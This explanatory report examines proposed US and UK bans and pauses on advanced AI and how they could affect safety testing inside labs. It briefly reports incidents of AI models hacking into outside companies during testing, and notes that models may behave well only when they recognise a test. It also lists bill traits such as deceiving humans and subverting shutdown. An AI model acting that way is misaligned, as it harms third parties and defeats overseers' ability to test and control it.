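# Moratoria on advanced AI development: what they would prohibit and whether they change safety testing inside labs

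## What a moratorium on AI development is, and what safety testing in a lab involves

A moratorium on AI development is a legal halt to a defined activity, usually training AI models above some level of capability, that lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Researchers and campaigners have called for one since 2023. By September 2026, bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban artificial superintelligence, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains.

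The companies that a moratorium law would bind, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also run most of the safety tests on their own models. Outsiders learn much of what they know about the dangers of those models from these tests. A law that halts development could therefore change the testing too, and it isn't obvious whether the change would be for better or worse.

Most proposals aim at frontier models. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, a threshold that moves every few months. Superintelligence is even harder to define. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the technology, describes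 it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release for the same campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. This difference would matter much more in a criminal statute than it does in a petition.

### Bans, pauses, licences and voluntary halts

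People use "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" loosely, but the useful distinction is how the halt ends. A moratorium ends when a set condition is met, such as a regulator issuing safety rules, while a permanent ban lasts until a new law lifts it. Under a licensing rule, development continues, but a company needs government approval before it trains or releases each covered model, and test results are the natural evidence to submit. A voluntary pause is a company's own decision, and the company can end it at any time.

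One law can combine several of these. The proposed US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and external audits. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records both statements. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 has since ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's article *Democrat calls for AI development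 pause and superintelligence ban*.

Voluntary pauses, by contrast, have already happened. Altman said that a breach by OpenAI's own AI agents in July 2026 forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that his company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on successor models, according to Phillips' *Call Me A Radical* (2026).

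Two other American proposals are also called moratoria but differ from a moratorium on AI development. The first is a federal freeze on state AI laws, which would stop state legislatures from regulating AI but would not limit what a lab may train. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The second is a halt to building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal one in March 2026, and more than 100 local communities had by then enacted their own, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The sponsors present their bill as a way to slow AI down, but a lab could keep training models in the data centres it already has.

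### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

The first widely noticed call for a halt was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If that failed, they wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so even this early proposal treated a pause as a means to better testing. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

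The institute's next statement, released on 22 October 2025 and covered that day in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no time limit. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Hardin quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is a moratorium by the definitions above, since it has end conditions. But the statement names nobody to judge whether those conditions have been met, and if nobody has the authority to end a moratorium, it would be hard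 to tell from a permanent ban.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early version had 1,171 signatures, and the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They worried that AI may soon automate AI research and lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, faster than people can understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

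The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development but does not ask anyone to use it. The blogger thezvi stressed this distinction when he endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and thought it explained why so many senior people could sign. He also reproduced a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories did not all agree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but poor evidence that they would support any particular bill.

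Sanders introduced the Senate version of the American bill on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Both went to committee, and neither had become law when The Standard reported on them in November. In early December Sanders said he meant to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

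As of early December 2026, no country is known to have a moratorium on advanced AI development or a ban on superintelligence in force. The closest measure is a city ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana. On 4 November the city council voted to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city, with fines of up to $2,500 a day. The ordinance does not cover research, and the mayor still had to sign it, according to RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026). RedState, which opposes the ordinance, writes that the ban would end only if scientists agreed that the technology is safe to 99.9999 percent certainty. It also lists a requirement that more than 95 percent of registered voters consent, but the council removed that rule before the vote, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims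 to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He hopes that hundreds of cities will copy it and force legislators at higher levels of government to act.

### The life of a frontier model, and the tests along the way

A law that forbids "development" covers several distinct activities, and different tests belong to each. It helps to follow one imaginary model.

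AI development begins with pretraining. The lab feeds a neural network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make it better at predicting the next token. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. By a common rule of thumb, the training compute, or total number of arithmetic operations, is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ operations. The House bill sets its compute threshold, the amount of training above which the pause applies, at 10²⁵ operations.

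Safety testing during pretraining is limited. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals and can run capability tests on them, but a model at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. It may score low only because it has not yet been trained to answer questions.

The next stage is post-training. In fine-tuning, the lab trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of a model's ability to act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, comes from this stage, as do many of its dangers.

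The dangerous-capability tests become informative at this point. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. The tests range from written questions to long exercises in a simulated network. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that itself tests frontier models, found in its original 2024 study that each policy it examined included capability thresholds and a commitment to run evaluations that show whether a model is approaching them. A survey of written policies can't show how well the companies carry them out.

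A poor result on a capability test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it may have refused, lacked a tool, or needed another try. Testers try to rule out these explanations through elicitation, which can mean rewriting the prompts, supplying software tools, allowing many attempts, or giving the model extra training on the kind of task in question. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, about 92%. Testers may also use a version of the model with its refusals weakened, since a thief or a determined misuser might obtain one. Strong elicitation carries its own risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was testing two models with weakened refusals on a benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke into the AI company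 Hugging Face.

Alignment audits examine what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Auditors place the model in staged situations where it could deceive its users, sabotage a task or evade oversight, and observe how it behaves. They may also read the reasoning it writes out before it acts, or examine its internal activity for signs that the written reasoning is incomplete. However, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter said, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

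The lab then starts using the model in its own work, which is called internal deployment. Staff may have it write code or run experiments for weeks before the public hears of it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this stage. An audit before internal use and close monitoring during it are very important, because the model may have access to the company's own systems. Yet the deadline for the full set of tests has often been public release.

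Before release, the lab adds safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers. It then has people, known as red teams, look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Around this time, the lab may also give access to outside evaluators, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations such as METR. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Labs commonly publish a summary of the test results, called a system card. They continue to work on the model after release, and each substantial update may change what it can do.

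### Two routes from a moratorium to the tests

A moratorium could change this testing directly, by making a test unlawful or compulsory. According to The Standard, the House bill's pause would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems. Asking a finished model a list of questions involves none of these, but elicitation with extra training involves at least one. Unless a law exempts such elicitation, a ban on fine-tuning would remove some of the most searching tests and leave the superficial ones. A law could also require testing. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the American sponsors say that the pause should last until "rigorous federal testing and oversight" is in place, and that a new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every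 stage.

A moratorium can affect safety testing indirectly, by leaving a test legal but changing what a company gains or loses from knowing the result. Suppose a law forbids a precursor trait, a capability that legislators treat as a step towards superintelligence. A lab that tests for the trait and finds it now knows that it has a prohibited system. The House bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, and a failed safety test in the company's files is strong evidence that someone knew of the risk. Lawyers might therefore advise the company to test less, but they might equally advise it to test more, because a prosecutor could argue that deliberately not testing was itself reckless.

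The condition for ending a pause also affects labs' incentive to test. If a pause lifts only when developers can show that their systems are safe, labs have a reason to produce good test results. If it lifts when a regulator finishes writing rules, a lab's testing can't end the pause sooner, and labs have less commercial reason to test new models while they have no release planned. On the other hand, a pause frees researchers and chips that would have gone into the next training run, and a company can choose to use them for safety tests or other work.

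## What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains three prohibitions, and an AI system could violate one without violating the others. The Act would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system that shows one of six precursor traits, and pause work on every system above a compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running. The superintelligence ban received the most press coverage, but the other two prohibitions would affect AI companies much sooner.

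Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, announced it on 3 September 2026 with a short summary. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* noted at the time that they had not yet released the full text. They introduced the bill almost three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, after changing its central definition. Some of the sharpest criticism dates from early September, so it responds to the earlier summary.

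### The permanent ban on superintelligence

The September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, classified a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human thinking in a wide variety of fields or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

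When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, their press release defined superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance across "most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes this definition in full, and The Standard describes the House bill in much the same way. The press release also omits the words about easy modification, which may mean little because press releases shorten what they describe. But every later account also uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed".

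Dropping the word "match" narrows the ban considerably. Several AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence generally refers to something beyond that. The summary's wording would have made AGI illegal. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If the summary had been law, a prosecutor could have used his statement as evidence. Under the later wording, the prosecutor would have to show that the model is better than humans in most domains, not just as good.

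Even the definition in the September summary would exclude the software in basic computers and smartphones, because it required human-level performance across a broad range of domains. A phone's calculator, for example, outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but that is only one domain. *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), a commentary on the conservative website Townhall, was therefore wrong to argue that the definition was so broad that it could theoretically cover such software.

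A better version of this criticism is that "human cognitive performance" could refer to several different standards. A model might know more law and medicine than the average adult and still be worse than a competent lawyer or doctor. It might already outperform the average adult in many domains, but the best specialists in very few. It is also unclear how to count domains, such as whether mathematics is one domain or algebra and geometry are two. The new department or a court would have to settle these questions, and the answers could move the legal line by years of AI progress.

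Under the language about destroying or disempowering humanity, a system could qualify without being better than humans at most things. For example, an AI that was extremely good at designing pathogens and poor at everything else might qualify. Nobody can test directly whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer it from narrower tests, such as how well the system breaks into simulated networks. Experts would probably disagree about how much those tests prove.

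### The ban on precursor traits

The precursor ban is probably the most far-reaching part of the bill. According to Del Schlangen, who quotes the text in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill treats a trait as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six such traits. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

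The Act's prohibitions apply to many people outside the labs. A ban on possession could affect a cloud company that stores a model for a customer, or a student who has downloaded an open-weight model (a model whose developer published the parameters for anyone to use). A ban on funding could affect investors. Because internal use counts as deployment, a company could not avoid the ban by keeping a powerful model to itself.

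Schlangen and Roll Call between them identify five of the six traits:

- the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

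The sixth may be the ability to resist being shut down, though this is an inference. The September summary named "subverting shutdown commands" alongside unauthorized cyberattacks as an example of a dangerous capability, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* included it among the capabilities the legislation would prohibit. Hacking ended up on the list, so the other example plausibly did too.

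The ban's scope also depends on whether the list is complete or only gives examples. If any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence is a precursor, ordinary programming skill might qualify, and so might the ability to plan a long task. Schlangen reads the prohibition as applying to the six listed traits, which is more workable. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the drafters have a good reason to prefer a closed list.

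#### Do today's models already have the traits?

Schlangen's main objection is that current models already have precursor traits, by the sponsors' own account. In a press release in the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors claim that current AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, so he argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs have already developed. METR estimated in November that AI use was behind most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Schlangen allows that people could still debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

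His argument about research is plausible but not conclusive. AI research involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and deciding what the results mean. A model that writes the code automates part of this process, but it is less clear whether it automates "the process", and a defence lawyer would argue that it doesn't. American courts sometimes resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they would give a press release much less weight than the statute's text.

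The argument is stronger for hacking, because there have been real incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. MeriTalk's article lists all of these incidents among the sponsors' reasons for the bill. These companies would find it very difficult to argue that the models involved lack the capacity to hack into computers.

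The scope of the remaining traits depends heavily on wording. Any language model that can write a crime novel can write a convincing lie, so a *capacity* to deceive is close to universal among chatbots. The drafters may have meant models that tend to deceive the people in charge of them, but a tendency is different from a capacity and would need different language. "Uplift" in weapons design means help beyond what a person could manage without the model, but textbooks and search engines help too, and the sponsors have set no minimum amount in their public statements. A system that can "modify its own functions" might be one that retrains its own neural network, or an ordinary agent that saves notes and writes small programs for its own later use.

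The sponsors have not really disputed that the precursor ban would affect existing models, and they may want it to. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as developing biochemical weapons or new AI in place of humans. An immediate halt would have little effect if no system were close to having these capabilities. So the effect Schlangen identified may be deliberate rather than a drafting mistake, in which case the disagreement is about whether current frontier models are dangerous enough to prohibit.

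Even so, a broad precursor ban would fit badly with the bill's pause. The Standard reports that companies could not deploy *unreleased* systems during the pause, which implies that released systems would stay in service. But if the leading released models have a precursor trait, the precursor ban would make it illegal even to possess them, and the pause would have little left to regulate. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Those remarks are compatible with a broad precursor ban, because most AI products are much weaker than frontier models.

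A company whose model had a precursor trait might be able to keep the model if it removed the trait. The September summary lists the removal of dangerous capabilities separately from the destruction of superintelligence, and the department would supervise both. Removal might be possible for some knowledge about weapons. It would be much harder for hacking, because a model needs largely the same skills to find and fix a security flaw as to find and exploit it.

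#### Recursive self-improvement

Casar has presented the bill as a response to recursive self-improvement. On a press call in September, he called this a critical part of the bill, according to Common Dreams. But Schlangen found that the bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it. To cover recursive self-improvement, the bill therefore has to rely on the trait about automating or accelerating AI research.

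That trait is broader than recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI tool lets human engineers run experiments four times as fast, while the engineers still decide what to build and check each result. No AI system has designed its own successor, but the tool has arguably "greatly accelerated" AI research, and the bill would prohibit it. That would suit people who think any large acceleration is dangerous, but people who worry specifically about AI systems building AI systems without human involvement would want a narrower rule.

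### The pause on advanced systems

The pause depends on how much computation was used to train a system, not on what the system can do. Under the House bill, an "advanced" AI system is generally one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, the two kinds of arithmetic that AI chips perform. Counting both stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching from one to the other. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

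Before training starts, a developer can estimate where a planned model would fall by using the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

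A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion with the same data raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the pause applies. The developer could keep the larger model below the threshold by training it on fewer than about 8.3 trillion tokens, but the model would probably be worse.

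The formula covers pretraining, but if the law counts all training, as the description of the House bill suggests, later stages add to the total. A developer who used 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining could use only another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning before reaching the threshold. A company could therefore legally pretrain a model and then be barred from completing it.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is twice the bill's threshold, so the bill would stop a company from training a model with as much compute as a frontier model used more than three years ago. The 2023 open letter asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the bill is stricter in terms of compute. However, compute is a rough measure of capability, and any fixed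 threshold becomes weaker over time as developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

While the pause lasts, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, "modify" includes small changes to models that are already public. If someone found a new way to get a released chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer might not be allowed to retrain the model to refuse. The same wording would affect safety tests that involve extra training. A hospital might also have to wait to fine-tune a large open-weight model on its own records, even though it is not an AI developer in the ordinary sense.

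The three prohibitions can give quite different results for the same system:

- A translation model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train is under the threshold. If it has none of the six traits, it stays legal.
- A coding agent that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations is also outside the pause. But if it can run machine-learning experiments by itself, it may have a precursor trait, and then the bill would ban it however small it is.
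- A model for medical research that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have no dangerous abilities at all, and its developer would still have to stop working on it until the pause ended. If it were good enough at designing molecules to help someone make a chemical weapon, the end of the pause would not help.

#### When the pause would end

The Standard reports that the pause would last until the department is fully staffed and has established the safety rules that the bill requires. The pause has no fixed end date, so it could last for months or many years. An advisory board would provide scientific and technical advice.

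The staffing requirement is odd because large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so someone would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. It also gives politicians a lot of control over the length of the pause. The president would nominate the secretary, the Senate would vote on the nomination, and Congress would provide the money. An administration could extend the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. The second possibility is more relevant for now because Donald Trump's administration opposes the idea of a pause. A condition based on the quality of the rules, or on evidence about the models, would be harder to manipulate this way but also harder to write.

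After the pause, a licensing system would replace it. Companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call. The bans on superintelligence and on precursor traits would remain, and no published description of the bill mentions an end condition for either.

### Penalties for people and companies

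The prison term has drawn the most attention. People who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, as well as fines. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Schlangen refers to "policymakers" at AI companies when discussing the criminal penalties, which suggests that the threat of prison applies mainly to people who set company policy and less to junior engineers. The September summary extended the penalties to people who attempt to violate or circumvent the law.

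Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive might read an internal memo saying that a new model might be greatly speeding up the company's research, and keep the model running. If the law required intent or knowledge, a prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the model had a forbidden trait. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor only has to prove that she knew there was a serious risk that it did and unjustifiably went ahead. The difference is especially large here because a precursor is defined by what "could" happen, so she would be on trial for ignoring a risk that her model had a trait that could lead to something that doesn't yet exist.

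There is still a good argument for the lower standard. If only people who knew about a trait were liable, executives could avoid liability by making sure they never found out.

The sponsors defend the length of the sentence by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. As a judgment about possible harm, the comparison is consistent with their other claims, but it works less well for fair notice. Someone enriching uranium for a bomb knows what the material is, while a developer may learn that a model has a precursor trait only after training it, because testing can reveal abilities nobody planned for. By then the developer already possesses the prohibited system.

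Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies normally get their charters from a state, but Schlangen refers to "federally chartered AI companies", so the bill may require AI developers to hold a federal charter that the federal government could revoke. Dissolving a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and serving millions of customers would be extreme, and a regulator might hesitate to do it for anything but the worst violation. For lesser violations, the personal penalties would probably deter people more than the corporate one.

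### Should the ban be permanent, and should one country go first?

Some critics accept much of the sponsors' case but think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed it the day it was announced. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for AI regulation for years, repeated his 2023 recommendation to the Senate that the United States create an AI agency. He saw arguments for and against a temporary pause and thought one might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. But he rejected a ban that was both permanent and unilateral.

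Marcus wrote his post before the bill's text was available, and the definition he was responding to later became narrower. The bill would not pause all AI development in the United States, contrary to another commentator's claim that he included in the post. But his two main complaints still apply to the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced. The superintelligence ban has no end condition, and neither the ban nor the pause depends on action by other countries.

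Supporters of the bill have said little about why the ban should be permanent. The Los Angeles Times published statements from people who endorsed the bill, including AI company employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should be gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, and that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". These are good reasons to stop now, but not to keep the ban if researchers eventually learn how to build such systems safely. Marcus's temporary pause would give both men much of what they ask for.

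One practical advantage of a permanent ban over a pause is that it has no end condition for companies to lobby about, weaken or claim to have met. Congress could still repeal the ban if the science changed, but repeal takes a new majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, so it might be slow even when the evidence was good.

The complaint that the United States would be acting alone is harder for the sponsors to answer. The bill would direct the country to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the American prohibitions would apply even if these efforts failed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance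 for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a reasonable argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what happens if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue.

Sanders compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War and pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, had negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The example strongly supports negotiation but gives less support to this bill, because Reagan agreed to limits that bound both sides and did not give up American missiles first in the hope that the Soviet Union would follow. Sanders could say that a country that has stopped its own companies is more credible when it asks others to stop, while his opponents would say that it has less to offer in return.

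Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Earlier in September he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. So the bill has failed to win over some of the people most worried about the technology. Many of them object to its timing, and would pause or ban development after a deal with China or together with one.

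### What happens to the bill now

The bill was unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. It went to the oversight committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate. In September, the sponsors said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats retook the House and Senate in the November elections. In November, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to lead the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

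The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, along with any committee work on it. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce their bill under new numbers. They could change the text when they do, for example to say which humans the definition refers to or to state that the list of traits is closed.

Even if the new Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

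Casar has started to promote a smaller alternative, a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November he posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. The limit he described would apply until "we have better control on the situation". That would make it a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, and so closer to what Marcus said he could accept.

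A skinny bill could leave out the new department and the compute threshold, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked Casar how a ban on it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which never defines the term. Unless the drafters write a new definition, the skinny bill would rely on the Act's wording about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and Schlangen's objection would apply in full.

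## What other proposed bans and pauses would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban certain capabilities and pause large training runs. Other proposals have a single target, such as new data centres, training compute or the use of AI to build better AI. Two more would let development continue but require companies to submit to tests or wait. A lab could comply with one proposal while doing what another forbids.

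### The UK bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill's ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

The American sponsors define superintelligence mainly by comparing it with human thinking, whereas ControlAI's British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids the question of which humans a system has to outperform. But nobody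 can safely test whether a system could defeat the British army, so in practice the bill depends on its rules about precursors.

The draft lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. This definition is narrower than the American list, which might cover a model that only helps a person design a weapon. The home secretary could add more skills with Parliament's approval.

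The American Act would forbid anyone to possess a system that has a precursor trait. The British draft would instead make it a crime to develop superintelligence or help develop it, and would count work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as helping. A company could therefore keep a model that is already good at hacking, but could not set out to make its next model better at it.

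A company that only wants a better general-purpose model could still be prosecuted, because the offence also covers reckless conduct. If its work materially improves a precursor skill, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would then have to show that the company failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Because failing to think about the risk is enough, this is a lower bar than the usual American test, which requires consciously disregarding it. Most new frontier models are better at programming, which tends to make them better at hacking. The bill would therefore probably discourage frontier training in Britain generally, although it has no compute threshold and doesn't mention a pause.

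Individuals could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the American bill. Organisations could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, a lighter penalty than the American bill's forced dissolution. After a conviction, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of the relevant models, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. The text still has drafting errors. For example, the penalty for ignoring the government's prescribed precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that places a duty on the home secretary.

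The ban has no end condition. The home secretary could also order renewable temporary halts, called emergency directions, of up to six months each. A developer that had broken no law could receive one if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of capability.

The bill would apply only to work done in the United Kingdom. It would not cover a training run that an American company plans and carries out in Texas, but it could cover one that a London office designs and manages on chips in Texas, because the bill counts organisational and technical steps as well as the computing.

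The bill is very unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support this one, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel said he hoped the bill would create pressure and wanted AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

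### A halt to data centre construction

Sanders' U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre, including sites that are already partly built. It would not restrict research.

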